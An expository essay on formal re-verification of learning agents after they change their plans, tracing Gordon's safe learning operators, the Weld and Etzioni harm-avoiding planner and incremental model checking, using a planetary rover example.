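# Re-verifying agents after they learn: early research and its echoes in the AI safety work of the 2010s

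## Why a safety proof lapses when an agent learns

Re-verification means checking that a requirement proved of an agent still holds after the agent has learned something. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a requirement. The proof applies to the system as it was at the time, and a learning agent changes afterwards. Between 1994 and about 2005 a handful of researchers worked on this problem, above all Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who later published as Gordon-Spears and then as Spears. The problem came up again in the AI safety and reinforcement learning research of the 2010s, but we cannot infer from this whether the later researchers had read the earlier work.

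Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, gives a small example resembling the Pathfinder mission to Mars. A lander has released two rovers on a planet. The far rover collects samples and data and hands them to the middle rover, which carries them to the lander. The lander transmits data to Earth. Each machine follows a simple plan made up of states: the far rover is either COLLECTING or DELIVERING, the middle rover is RECEIVING or DELIVERING, and the lander is TRANSMITTING, RECEIVING or PAUSING. At every time step, each machine takes an action its current state allows, observes what the others did, and moves to its next state accordingly. The designers want a guarantee that the middle rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting, because the lander would then be taking in new data while sending old data to Earth. Gordon ran an automatic checker on the three plans together,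 and the guarantee held.

Suppose the lander learns to stay in TRANSMITTING after it transmits while the middle rover is receiving. Under the original plan, it would have moved to RECEIVING. The change gives the lander no new action or state, but it invalidates the guarantee, which depended on timing. Before the change, whenever the middle rover switched to DELIVERING, the same joint step took the lander out of TRANSMITTING, so the two states never coincided. Now they can. If the far rover delivers, the middle rover receives and the lander transmits from the starting position (COLLECTING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING), the next position is (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING). There the middle rover can only deliver, and the lander may well transmit at the same time.

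Gordon points out the newly reachable state, and the violation follows from the plans as she prints them. Those plans also violate a second property the designers wanted, that every delivery by the far rover eventually leads to the lander receiving something, because the lander can now transmit forever.

### Plans and properties

The plans in this example are finite-state automata. Each has a finite set of states, one or more of them initial, and labelled transitions that specify which actions are allowed in each state and which state each action leads to. The transitions do not determine which of the allowed actions the agent will take. A plan S therefore permits every action sequence the agent could produce by starting in an initial state and following the transitions. Gordon uses the standard term "language" for the set of these sequences and writes it L(S). The sequences are infinite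 because the agents have no scheduled end.

The joint plan of several agents is called the product automaton. Each of its states combines one state from each agent, as in the triples above, and it has a joint transition only where every agent's own plan allows that agent's part.

A property is a precise requirement on behaviour that is either true or false of a plan. The notation S ⊨ P (S satisfies P) means that every sequence in L(S) meets the requirement P, so a single bad sequence makes P false of S. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, is too general to be a property. Gordon gives "Never delete a user's file" as an example of a testable requirement. A verified agent is therefore safe only with respect to the properties somebody wrote down, and only as far as the automaton is a fair model of the agent.

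Two classes of property matter most here:

- An invariance property, written □¬p, is the requirement that p never happens. The sign □ stands for "always" and ¬ for "not". In the example, p is the joint action "middle rover delivers and lander transmits".
- A response property, written □(p → ◇q), is the requirement that every trigger p is eventually followed by a response q, with ◇ standing for "eventually". In the example, p is a delivery by the far rover and q is the lander receiving.

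In *Model Checking*, their lecture for the 2007 Turing Award, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis distinguish two broader classes, safety properties ("nothing bad happens") and liveness properties ("something good happens"). An invariance property is a safety property, and a response property is a liveness property. When an agent breaks an invariance property, an observer can point to the step where it happened. When it breaks a response property, only the whole infinite sequence shows the failure, because at any finite time the response might still be on its way.

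### Checking a plan

Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a finite model to decide whether a property holds. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis with a colleague in France, proposed it independently in the early 1980s as an alternative to writing correctness proofs by hand. If the property fails, most model checkers also produce a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends in the violation. Clarke considers counterexamples invaluable for finding faults, and some engineers use model checking only for that purpose.

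For an invariance property, the checker starts from each initial state, follows every transition, and looks for the forbidden action. A response property takes more work. Because the plan has finitely many states, any infinite run must eventually go round a cycle, so the checker looks for a reachable cycle that can repeat forever while some trigger goes without its response.

A check is sound if its "safe" verdicts are always right, and complete if its "unsafe" verdicts are always right. An unsound check may let an agent go on operating with a broken guarantee, while a check that is sound but incomplete only rejects some harmless learning steps. Exhaustive search is both sound and complete. The faster checks that Gordon developed are all sound for the properties she designed them for, but some are incomplete.

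### The problem stated exactly

Let o be a learning step that turns plan S into plan S' = o(S). We know that S satisfies property P, written S ⊨ P. The question is whether S' also satisfies P.

The old proof covers the sequences in L(S') that were already in L(S), but not the new ones. So S' satisfies P exactly when every sequence that is in L(S') but not in L(S) satisfies P. The proof lapses in the sense that it no longer establishes P, though P may still hold.

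How much must be re-verified depends on the learning step. Suppose the lander's transmitter is damaged and the lander deletes the action "transmit" from its plan. Every remaining sequence of actions was possible before, so the old verdict still holds. Gordon's theorems of 1998 to 2000 identify learning steps that, like this one, cannot break a verified property. But adding a single transition can break one. If the agent can reach the new transition, and that transition permits the forbidden action p, then □¬p no longer holds.

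Preserving safety properties does not guarantee that the agent still does its job. A plan that allows no action sequences satisfies every property, because it contains no sequence that could break one. Gordon therefore notes that the learner must check separately that it has not produced a useless plan.

With several agents, the properties must hold for the joint plan, but learning usually changes one agent's own plan, which complicates the lander's case. When an agent acts alone, redirecting a transition in its plan back to the state it came from cannot break an invariance property. In the product automaton, however, the same edit can make joint states reachable that were not reachable before. Careful reading of the plans would not reliably catch such problems. The three machines have only 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states, yet Gordon thought most readers would find it difficult or impossible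 to tell by inspection whether the original plans satisfied the two properties.

### Why not check everything again?

Running the model checker again after every learning step works well for one small plan but is harder for a joint plan, whose size is the product of the sizes of the individual plans. If n agents have m states each, the joint plan can have as many as mⁿ states, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Clarke and colleagues call this the state explosion problem and describe it as the major problem in model checking. Researchers have found ways around it for many special types of system, but complexity theory shows that it is unavoidable in the worst case.

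Gordon's larger experiments used three agents with 45 states each, which gives

45 × 45 × 45 = 91,125 joint states.

With 12 possible joint actions, the transition table has 91,125 × 12 = 1,093,500 entries. A fourth agent of the same size raises the number of joint states to about 4.1 million, and a fifth raises it to about 185 million. Emerson suggests in his part of the Turing lecture that plain enumeration, which stores every state explicitly, may be adequate for systems of around a million states. By that estimate, a system of three such agents is small enough to enumerate, but adding a fourth makes it too large.

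Some properties take much longer to check than others, so checking time doesn't depend only on the number of states. On Gordon's workstation, rebuilding the joint plan of 91,125 states and checking an invariance property from scratch took about 0.4 seconds. After one particular kind of learning step, checking a response property from scratch took 48 minutes on average. The difference comes largely from the search for cycles, because the checker starts another search at each suspect state it reaches, and in the response-property runs it found thousands of violations.

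Hardware and algorithms have improved a good deal since. *TraceFix* (2026), which checks and repairs coordination protocols for groups of software agents, includes a seven-agent protocol with 7.7 million distinct states, and its model checker finished every protocol in under a minute. So 91,125 states is a small problem today. But the number of states still grows rapidly as models get larger. *Symbolic Model Checking using Intervals of Vectors* (2026) lists this state explosion among the most significant challenges in the field and predicts that it will persist as models become more sophisticated. In *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), removing inessential detail from a voting model cut memory and time by up to a factor of a hundred, but this only raised the number of voters that could be handled before memory ran out from three or four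 to six or seven.

Such reduction techniques already existed in the 1990s, and one team had used them on a system with 10¹²⁰ states. Gordon had reservations about relying on them because many applied only to restricted kinds of system, few were fully automatic, and none took advantage of the system having just been verified and then changed in only one place.

Verification also has to be faster when an agent learns. Engineers who verify a design once, before anyone uses it, can let the checker run overnight. An agent that learns in the field must be re-verified after every change, possibly during an emergency. Under Gordon's scheme, the agent changes its plan in small steps, so it may have to wait for very many checks.

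### Four answers

Researchers have responded to the problem in four main ways, which differ in when the checking happens and in what the designer gives up.

One approach is to allow only changes known to preserve the property. Gordon calls such a change a "safe machine learning method", or SML; a plainer name is safe learning operator. A mathematician proves once, in advance, that a change preserves the property, so the agent doesn't have to check it at run time, however large its plan. The drawback is that the change the learner needs may not be permitted.

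Another approach is to let the agent learn more freely and re-check after each change. If the check fails, the agent can return to its previous plan and try a different learning step, or it can keep what it learned and repair the plan in some other way. Because re-checking takes time, much of the research went into incremental re-verification, which examines only what the change could have affected. Gordon combined this with the previous approach by having the agent consult the list of safe operators and re-check only if the learning step is not on it.

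A designer can also leave the learned plan alone and add a separate component that monitors the agent at run time and overrides any action that would violate the property. Shielding, a reinforcement learning technique from the later 2010s, works this way. Gordon considered a run-time check for the simple case of a forbidden action, but objected in a footnote that blocking the action does not ensure that the rest of the plan is good. A component that only blocks forbidden actions also has nothing to block when the agent violates a response property by never responding.

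The remaining option is to require a proof before the change takes effect. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's 1994 planning method is similar in that it adds an action to a plan only if the action's effects do not violate certain kinds of requirement. From 2003 onwards, other researchers considered requiring proofs for programs that rewrite themselves. For a finite plan, this differs from re-checking mostly in timing, since the model checker will settle the question either way given enough time and memory. The difference matters much more for programs in general, which have no finite list of states to search. A change to such a program can be safe and still have no proof that anyone can find, in which case a system that requires proof will reject it.

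## 1994: plans that must do no harm, and programs checked again after edits

Gordon presented her work of 2000 as an answer to a "call to arms" by two University of Washington researchers, Weld and Etzioni (1994). *The First Law of Robotics* warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless their builders had some credible way of making them safe. Its examples are fairly ordinary accidents in which a machine achieves its goal but causes harm by the way it does so. A construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent, or "softbot", told to bring disk use below 90 per cent, deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

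### A restricted idea of harm

Weld and Etzioni considered several ways to give an agent a full account of what counts as harm, and thought all of them required too much computation or engineering work. If the agent uses a utility function, which ranks states of the world from worst to best, it must search for the best plan, and in the worst case it must examine every plan. The agent could instead prove in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless before taking it, but this is also intractable. Engineers could build safe reactions into the agent by hand, but they would have to do this again for every goal, and for every user with a different idea of harm.

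"The First Law of Robotics" (1994) restricts what the agent can know about harm so that checking a plan takes little computation. The agent accepts any plan that reaches its goal and breaks none of a list of constraints. The paper also keeps the usual assumptions of classical planning: the agent knows the initial state completely and correctly, only the agent changes the world, and every action has a single predictable result.

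The main constraint is dont-disturb(C), where C is a logical sentence. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and Wⱼ the state after its j-th action. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every step j and every way θ of filling in the variables in C,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

Any instance of C that was true at the start must therefore be true after every action. This is close to an invariance property, except that it takes the initial state as its baseline. If C requires a user's files to be unreadable by others and one of them is already readable, the agent need not fix that file, but it must not expose any of the rest. The baseline also ensures that any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, since an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. For ordinary behavioural constraints, no general procedure can tell whether a given set is consistent.

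### Deleting a file safely

Suppose the agent must free some disk space under the constraint

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)).

The sign ∨ means "or", so for any file f, either a copy is on tape or the file still exists. The planner considers adding the action "rm paper.tex", the Unix command that deletes the file paper.tex. Before adding any action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out under what condition the effect would break the constraint. Here the effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file): paper.tex no longer exists. That makes the second half of the constraint false, so everything depends on the first half, and the test returns

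¬written.to.tape(paper.tex).

Deleting the file does harm if it is not on tape. If the test had returned "false", no conflict would have been possible and the planner could have added the action at once. As it is, the planner needs one of four repairs:

- Disavow. If the effect was already true in the initial state, the planner treats it as no problem and adds the action. This fails here because paper.tex existed at the start.
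- Confront. Some actions have an effect only under a condition, as when a copy command overwrites a file only if one of that name already exists. The planner can add the action and commit to making the condition false beforehand. This fails too, because "rm" deletes the file unconditionally.
- Evade. The planner makes sure that the harmful condition will not hold after the action. It needs written.to.tape(paper.tex) to be true once the file has gone. Deleting a file doesn't alter the tape, so it is enough for the copy to be there beforehand. The planner adds this as a new subgoal, and an archiving action achieves it.
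- Refuse. The planner drops the action and looks for another way to free the space.

The agent therefore archives paper.tex and then deletes it, or leaves it alone. If it has no tape and no other way to free the space, it must refuse the order, because dont-disturb constraints take priority over the user's request.

The test is fast, taking time proportional to e × c for an action with e effects and a constraint with c basic terms. Its influence on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to explore, which may speed the planner up, but it may also force a much deeper search for a safe plan, or one that never ends. Weld and Etzioni add that the test can be overcautious when an action still contains unfilled variables. They say it then remains sound but may lose completeness, and they suspect that restoring completeness would take exponential time in the worst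 case.

The claim of soundness seems too strong for the disavowal rule as printed. Suppose that after archiving and deleting paper.tex, the agent considers wiping the tape to serve some other part of its goal. Wiping has the effect ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), which was already true in the initial state, before the agent made the copy, so the rule allows it. But after the wipe, neither the file nor the copy exists, and the plan has violated the constraint. The definition of dont-disturb rules this plan out. The disavowal rule doesn't, because it considers only the initial state and ignores what the agent has done since, the same kind of error that makes an old safety proof unreliable after learning. A planner could fix this by applying disavowal only where no earlier action has changed the fact in question.

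### Cleaning up afterwards

Some changes are harmful only if the agent fails to undo them. For these, Weld and Etzioni define restore(C), which requires anything that C covered at the start to be true again when the plan ends. With restore(compressed(f)), an agent may uncompress an old mail file to search it, as long as it compresses the file again afterwards. The user's goal takes priority over restore constraints, whereas dont-disturb constraints take priority over the goal.

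The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring any mess. It then runs the same test on each action, adds a clean-up goal for everything the plan would leave disturbed, and extends the plan to meet these goals. It must also test the actions it adds, since wiping a counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor. If it cannot achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and moves on to the next.

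This procedure can leave a mess that a better plan would have avoided. If two actions would both reach the goal but only one has an irreversible effect, the planner may choose that one in the first phase and detect the problem too late. Revisiting its earlier choices would fix this but could lead to an exhaustive search. Weld and Etzioni had not encountered the problem in the cases they examined, and they attributed this to most actions in kitchens and file systems being easy to reverse.

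They openly listed many problems they had left unsolved, including agents that waste resources, agents that stand by while a person comes to harm, and above all worlds that change by themselves or that the agent knows only in part. Learning is not on the list. Their planner tests actions while building a plan, using fixed descriptions of what each action does. If the agent later alters the finished plan, or learns that an action has an effect missing from its description, the method does not call for a new test. Gordon thought their test resembled one of her own quick re-checks, but noted that their plans are worked out in advance to reach a goal, whereas hers run indefinitely and react to events.

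### Re-checking an edited program

Researchers in formal verification were meanwhile dealing with the changes programmers make when they edit their designs. In the same year, Sokolsky and Smolka's *Incremental Model Checking in the Modal Mu-Calculus* presented what they believed to be the first incremental model-checking algorithm for any logic. They built it for the Concurrency Factory, a set of tools for designing systems of parallel processes, so that industrial users could make a small change without repeating a long analysis.

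Lenzi, in *The Modal µ-Calculus*, describes the logic as modal logic extended with two operators, one for least and one for greatest fixed points. Modal logic can express "some step from here leads to a state where X holds" and "every step from here leads to a state where X holds". Fixed points allow X to appear in its own definition. "A deadlock is reachable", for instance, becomes

X = no step is possible here, or some step leads to a state where X holds.

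An equation like this can have more than one solution. Reachability is defined by the least fixed point, which is the smallest set of states that satisfies the equation. For an invariance property, the right solution is the greatest fixed point, the largest such set, and the equation says that X holds where nothing forbidden happens and every step leads to another state where X holds. Sokolsky and Smolka's algorithm covers the part of the logic in which least and greatest fixed-point definitions do not depend on each other circularly.

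To check from scratch, they used an existing algorithm from Cleaveland and Steffen's *A Linear-Time Model-Checking Algorithm for the Alternation-Free Modal Mu-Calculus*. It decides whether a process satisfies a formula in time proportional to the size of the process times the size of the formula, and it gives every part of the formula a truth value in every state.

Sokolsky and Smolka keep these truth values after the first check, along with a record of which values depend on which and a counter for each value. The counter records how many of the values it depends on are false if the formula requires something of every step, or how many are true if the formula requires something of at least one step.

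An edit is a set of added and deleted transitions, and it first affects only the states where those transitions begin. Suppose a formula X requires every step from a state to lead to a good state. Adding a transition from that state to a bad one makes X false, and deleting its only transition to a bad state makes X true, provided that X demands nothing else of the state. If a formula requires only some step to lead to a good state, adding a transition can make it true and deleting one can make it false. The algorithm then passes each changed value back to the states that can reach it in one step, then to their predecessors, until no more values change. It leaves the rest of the stored results alone.

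Cycles make this harder. Take three states A, B and C, where A leads to B and to C, B leads back to A, and something forbidden happens in C. The invariance property is false in all three, because A can reach C and B can reach A. If a programmer then deletes the transition from A to C, neither A nor B can reach anything forbidden, so the property should become true in both. But A stays marked false because B is, and B because A is. These values satisfy the equation, but they are not its greatest solution.

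Sokolsky and Smolka's algorithm changes the suspect value provisionally. It marks A true, which makes B true, which reduces A's counter of false values to zero. The counter is now consistent with the provisional value, so the algorithm keeps that value. If A had also led to some other bad state, the counter would have stayed above zero, and the algorithm would have reset A to false and undone the changes that followed from marking it true. Sokolsky and Smolka prove that the procedure always ends with the same truth values as a check from scratch, so it is both sound and complete.

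### How much time it saved

Their favourable test was Milner's scheduler, a ring of simple processes in which each starts the next. Verification researchers often use it as a benchmark because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of processes. Sokolsky and Smolka imagined a designer who verifies that the scheduler cannot deadlock, then simplifies the first process by leaving out the transition that starts it. The edited scheduler is stuck in its initial state. The times are in seconds:

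| Processes in the ring | First check, storing results | Re-check after the edit | Check from scratch, storing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 3.07 |
| 10 | 18.90 | 0.01 | 18.65 |

The re-check took a hundredth of a second at every size, and storing the extra information added almost no time to the first check. But Sokolsky and Smolka chose the example to show the algorithm at its best. The edit cuts the initial state off from all the others, so a changed value there cannot affect them.

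The scheduler also supports Gordon's warning about useless plans. Deleting a transition is safe by her definitions, but here it stopped the whole system. Unlike her invariance and response properties, the mu-calculus can express freedom from deadlock directly.

For an unfavourable case, they took a long chain of states ending in a deadlock and added one more transition at the end. A deadlock is still reachable from every state, so the answer stays the same. But the old last state is no longer deadlocked, and the algorithm provisionally marks it as unable to reach a deadlock. That change travels back along the whole chain to the start, where it turns out to be wrong, and the correction travels the full length again. The re-check took about 75 per cent longer than the first check.

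Better bookkeeping of this kind would not remove the problem, because one new transition can change the correct value at every state, and any algorithm must then visit them all. The worst-case time therefore grows with the size of the system, as it does for a check from scratch. Sokolsky and Smolka also proved that algorithms like theirs, which keep no global information between runs, cannot have a time limit based on the size of the edit alone. A programmer can tolerate an occasional slow re-check, but it is a more serious drawback for an agent that must respond in an emergency, because the agent cannot tell beforehand which of its changes will be slow to check.

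### Mapping the new system onto the old

In *Modelling techniques for evolving distributed applications*, Sekar, Lin and Ramakrishnan (1994) argue that no automatic method can carry over the properties already proved if programmers can change a specification however they like. They therefore designed a language, RL, in which the programmer writes each change as an explicit refinement of the earlier system. Most properties then carry over automatically. To check any new ones, RL compiles into finite-state automata that an ordinary model checker can handle.

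By Gordon's account, the method generates candidate functions that map the changed automaton and its property back to the earlier ones, and tests each candidate. If one fits, a theorem of Robert Kurshan's guarantees that the change is safe. Under such a mapping, every step of the new system should correspond to a step the old one could take. Suppose a designer splits the state "waiting" into "waiting with an empty buffer" and "waiting with a full buffer". Both map back to "waiting", and if each new transition matches an old one, every run of the new system follows a run that the earlier proof covered. Failing to find a mapping doesn't show that the property has been lost. Gordon objected that Sekar and colleagues gave no complexity results, and generating and testing mappings seemed to her to require a lot of computation.

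Work on edited designs continued long afterwards. In *Incremental Formal Verification of Hardware* (2011), Chockler, Ivrii and colleagues used information stored from earlier runs to re-verify circuit designs that had changed only slightly.

### Programmers' edits and agents' learning

Gordon surveyed the field in 2000 and found very little on model checking for systems that change. She named two notable exceptions, the papers by Sokolsky and Smolka and by Sekar and colleagues. She noted that both dealt with edits by users, and that no existing method applied to several agents when one of them adapts and so alters the behaviour of the whole. She knew the work first hand, having written a paper with Sokolsky and two others in 1999 on monitoring and steering groups of mobile agents.

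That claim is slightly too strong for Sokolsky and Smolka's algorithm, which takes a list of changed transitions and gives the same result whether a programmer or a learning agent produced the list. In their test case, the designer edited only one process in a ring. But the algorithm works on the combined system, so somebody must first work out how a change to one agent alters the joint plan. In Gordon's experiments with three agents of 45 states each, redirecting one transition for a single joint action could alter the joint plan in as many as 45 × 45 = 2,025 places. Rebuilding the joint plan from scratch took nearly half the total time of an invariance check, and an algorithm that starts from a finished list of changes saves none of that time.

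A learning agent's changes are also easier to check than a programmer's. Programmers may change anything, so a checker for their edits has to handle any set of added and deleted transitions. Gordon's agents changed their plans only through a fixed set of learning steps, so she could look for safe learning operators by examining each kind of step in turn.

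## 1998 to 2000: learning steps that cannot break a verified property

Gordon (1998), in *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers*, introduced the idea of learning steps that provably preserve a verified property. By Gordon's later account, that conference paper also covered agents that stop after a finite time, and learning steps that change the set of actions from which an agent builds its plan. "Asimovian Adaptive Agents" (2000) omits both and concentrates on agents that run indefinitely and learn by changing their transitions. Gordon (2001), in *APT Agents* (short for adaptive, predictable and timely), restates the framework more briefly.

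Goldman and Rosenschein had set a partial precedent in 1994 by describing changes to finite-state plans that guarantee coordination between agents. A developer had to make those changes by hand, but Gordon wanted the agents to make their own changes.

### Verify, deploy, learn, verify again

Before deploying the agents, designers can write the first plans by hand or evolve them in simulation. To evolve them, an algorithm starts with a population of random plans, picks some as parents, makes small random changes to them, scores the results by how well they achieve the agent's goals, and keeps the good ones. A high score does not guarantee that a plan is safe, so the designers then run a model checker on the plans and repair any that violate a property.

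In the field, each agent runs its best plan and keeps learning with the same algorithm, but with a population of one and one small change at a time. Gordon thought this practical where the environment changes gradually. The agents take turns learning. After each change, one of them rebuilds the joint plan if necessary and checks it again. If the check fails, the counterexample helps in choosing a different learning step or a repair, and the cycle repeats. Gordon left the repairs themselves to future research.

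Her theorems don't depend on evolution. She expected any learning method for plans of this type to consist of some combination of the same few changes.

Which learning steps are safe depends on who holds the plan. An agent working alone changes only its own plan. A team can share one joint plan, in which case the machine with the most computing power (the lander, in the planetary example) does the learning, checks the result and sends every agent a copy. Or each agent can keep and change its own plan, and the lander only collects the plans and checks their product. Some learning steps that are safe in the first two arrangements are unsafe in the third.

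Gordon used a 1991 newspaper report to show how a local change can damage a whole system. Electricity companies in New York could not meet demand, and AT&T tried to help by putting its own generators on the local grid. By her account, this caused an overload, AT&T lost power, and the failure spread from the regional telephone network to the national one and then to air traffic control. People made that change, but she expected software agents to make more and more changes like it.

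### What the lander can learn

The lander's plan is small enough to print in full. Its next state depends on its own action and on what the middle rover does at the same time:

| Lander's state | Lander's action | Next state if the middle rover receives | Next state if the middle rover delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRANSMITTING | transmit | RECEIVING | TRANSMITTING |
| TRANSMITTING | pause | PAUSING | TRANSMITTING |
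| RECEIVING | receive | TRANSMITTING | RECEIVING |
| PAUSING | pause | RECEIVING | TRANSMITTING |

Gordon's programs store plans in much the same way, and a learning step changes entries in the table. For the proofs, it is easier to think of a plan as a diagram with arrows between states. Each arrow, or transition, has a condition, which is the set of joint actions that make the agent follow it. For instance, the transition from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING has the condition "the middle rover receives and the lander transmits".

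Gordon builds her learning steps from four primitive operators:

- Delete removes a transition altogether. The lander might delete the one from TRANSMITTING to PAUSING.
- Specialise narrows the condition on a transition but leaves something of it. While the middle rover delivers, the lander stays in TRANSMITTING whether it transmits or pauses. Specialising could restrict this to pausing.
- Add creates a transition where there was none, such as one from RECEIVING to PAUSING.
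- Generalise widens the condition on an existing transition. The lander might learn that it can also receive while in TRANSMITTING, and then move to RECEIVING.

Changing which actions an agent may take usually involves several of these at once. When the lander with the damaged transmitter drops "transmit", it deletes the transition from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING, because only that action triggered it, and specialises the transition from TRANSMITTING back to itself.

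The two-step operators move a condition from one transition to another out of the same state. Suppose joint action z used to take the agent from state v₁ to state v₂, and the agent learns that z should take it to v₃ instead. The first step deletes the transition from v₁ to v₂ if z was its whole condition, and specialises it otherwise. The second step generalises the transition from v₁ to v₃ if it already exists, and adds it otherwise. This gives four combinations: delete+generalise, specialise+generalise, delete+add and specialise+add. Gordon calls all four "move". "Stay" is the special case in which v₃ is v₁. She considered it especially useful, because staying put is reasonable when the old destination is no longer desirable. A rover stuck at the lander could learn to remain in DELIVERING until it gets free.

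All this assumes that plans are deterministic, meaning that a joint action leads from a given state to at most one next state, and complete, meaning that the agent has a next state to go to whatever the other agents do. The two-step operators preserve determinism and completeness. Deleting a single transition can make a plan incomplete, and Gordon assumes that the learner avoids this.

### Why removing options is safe

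Deletion and specialisation preserve every linear-time property, that is, every property that is true or false of each action sequence taken by itself. Invariance and response properties are both of this kind.

Let S be the plan before the learning step and S' the plan after it, and suppose S ⊨ P. Take any action sequence that S' permits. There is then a path through S' that starts in an initial state and follows transitions whose conditions allow each action in turn. Deleting removed a transition, or specialising narrowed a condition, and neither put anything new into the plan. So every transition on this path was already in S, with a condition at least as wide. S therefore permitted the same sequence. But every sequence that S permitted meets P, so this one does too. As the choice of sequence was arbitrary, S' ⊨ P. In Gordon's notation,

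L(S') ⊆ L(S).

By her Theorems 1 and 2, adding transitions or widening conditions never makes the language smaller. It follows that deletion and specialisation are safe, but addition and generalisation are not guaranteed to be.

The result holds for response properties even when an agent deletes a transition on the way from a trigger to its response. Gordon raises the worry that the response could then no longer happen. The deletion does remove every sequence that reached the response by that route, but the remaining sequences were all in the old plan, and in each of them a response follows every trigger.

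Because the proof does not depend on the form of P, it also covers deadlines counted in steps, such as "the lander receives within five steps of every delivery". Gordon says her approach does not handle time limits, but that limitation seems to apply only to the other parts of the approach. She also says it does not handle plans that choose actions at random, and this limitation is more serious here. For example, a requirement might cap the probability of some accident at 1 per cent. An agent that deletes a harmless action will take its remaining actions more often, including the risky ones, and this may push the probability above the cap.

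The same argument shows when an agent can safely undo a deletion. Adding a transition is not safe in general, but if the lander's transmitter recovers and the lander restores "transmit", it is back to the plan that the designers verified before launch. An agent can delete and restore transitions freely, provided it never permits a sequence that the verified plan did not.

### Why moving an option can be safe

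An agent that only removes options cannot learn new responses. The two-step operators are more useful for learning them, and some of these operators preserve invariance properties.

Whether an invariance property □¬p holds depends only on which actions the agent can ever reach, not on their order. Gordon therefore concludes in Theorem 3 that a learning operator is guaranteed to preserve invariance properties exactly when it cannot make any unreachable action or state reachable. She distinguishes an operator's local effect, at the states and transitions it changes, from its global effect further along. Generalising can only have the local effect, because it makes the new action available at v₁, but v₃ was already reachable from there. Adding a transition can have both effects, because it may let the agent enter a part of the plan that it could never reach before.

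Delete+generalise and specialise+generalise make nothing newly reachable. The joint action z was available at v₁ before the change and is still available there. A transition from v₁ to v₃ already existed, so if the agent could reach v₁, it could also reach v₃. If the forbidden action was unreachable before the change, it therefore remains unreachable. "Stay" is safe for the same reason, even if it has to create a new transition, because that transition only leads back to v₁. Delete+add and specialise+add have no such guarantee because v₃ may have been unreachable before.

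This result is valuable for a single agent or a shared plan because invariance properties are very common in verification. Gordon cites research by Heitmeyer and colleagues to support the claim that many important applications need to test only these properties.

Response properties are harder to preserve because they depend on order. Gordon's counterexample uses a small plan and the property □(a → ◇d), which requires every a to lead eventually to a d. After a first action b, the agent is in state 2. There, action e keeps it in state 2, and action a takes it to state 3, after which d eventually follows. The property holds. The agent then applies "stay" to action a: it deletes the transition from state 2 to state 3 and allows a on the loop at state 2. Now the plan permits

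(b, a, a, a, ...),

in which the agent repeats a forever and never does d. No new action has become reachable. The agent has simply found a way to keep going without getting to the response.

Since state 2 already had a loop, this step is also a case of delete+generalise. For specialise+generalise, Gordon changes the example so that either f or a leads from state 2 to state 3, and the learner moves only a. The transition remains with condition f, but the bad sequence is the same.

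The rovers have the same problem if they share a joint plan. Call the example's two properties P1 (the middle rover never delivers while the lander transmits) and P2 (every delivery by the far rover eventually leads to the lander receiving). In the state (COLLECTING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING), the machines can take a joint action in which the far rover delivers, the middle rover receives and the lander transmits. This action normally leads to (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, RECEIVING), where the lander receives. If "stay" applies to the joint plan, all three machines stay in their current states after the action. P1 still holds, because the middle rover cannot deliver from there. P2 fails, because the machines can repeat the action forever, with the far rover delivering every time and the lander never receiving.

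Theorem 4 generalises the counterexample. No operator that can introduce a new sequence with an endlessly repeating part is guaranteed to preserve response properties. All the two-step operators can do this, so the agent has to check whether such properties still hold. This doesn't mean the operators usually break them, since the repeating part may well contain the response.

### The results together

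Gordon's results for the main operators follow. "Safe" means she proved in advance that the operator preserves the property, and "check" means the agent must verify the plan again.

| Learning step | Single or shared plan: invariance | Single or shared plan: response | Separate plans in a team: invariance | Separate plans in a team: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, specialise, delete an action | safe | safe | safe | safe |
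| Delete+generalise, specialise+generalise, stay | safe | check | check | check |
| Add, generalise, add an action | check | check | check | check |
| Delete+add, specialise+add, unrestricted move | check | check | check | check |

Where the table says "check", the agent can often use one of Gordon's faster re-checking algorithms instead of starting from scratch.

Gordon implemented the rovers as agents that learn in turn and keep separate plans, and reported significant time savings from combining the table with the faster checks. She also tried the approach on a board game in which one of two players evolves its strategy. The plans and learning steps were slightly different, and the property concerned a type of cyclic behaviour on the board. She reported only that the first experiences suggested the method would extend to such cases. These results are thin evidence for how often a useful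 learning step is on the safe list. That frequency cannot be determined from the theorems, and it probably matters more in practice than the proofs.

### One learner in a team

Three invariance guarantees in the middle row of the table no longer hold when the agents keep separate plans. The lander's earlier mistake, learning to stay in TRANSMITTING after it transmits while the middle rover receives, shows why for all three operators.

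A joint transition exists only if the conditions of the individual transitions overlap. Consider the joint transition

(COLLECTING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING) → (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING).

The middle rover can go from RECEIVING to DELIVERING only if it receives while the far rover delivers and the lander transmits. Under the original plan, the lander can remain in TRANSMITTING only if the middle rover delivers. The middle rover cannot receive and deliver in the same step, so no step meets both conditions and the joint transition does not exist.

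After the lander learns, its loop at TRANSMITTING also allows "the middle rover receives and the lander transmits". The loop's condition now overlaps with the middle rover's, which adds a transition to the joint plan. That transition breaks P1, even though the learning step only generalised an existing loop in the lander's own plan.

The word "stay" is misleading in a team. The lander stays, but the two rovers move on in the same step, so the joint plan moves too. Under Gordon's rule, "stay" in an individual plan can become an unrestricted move in the product.

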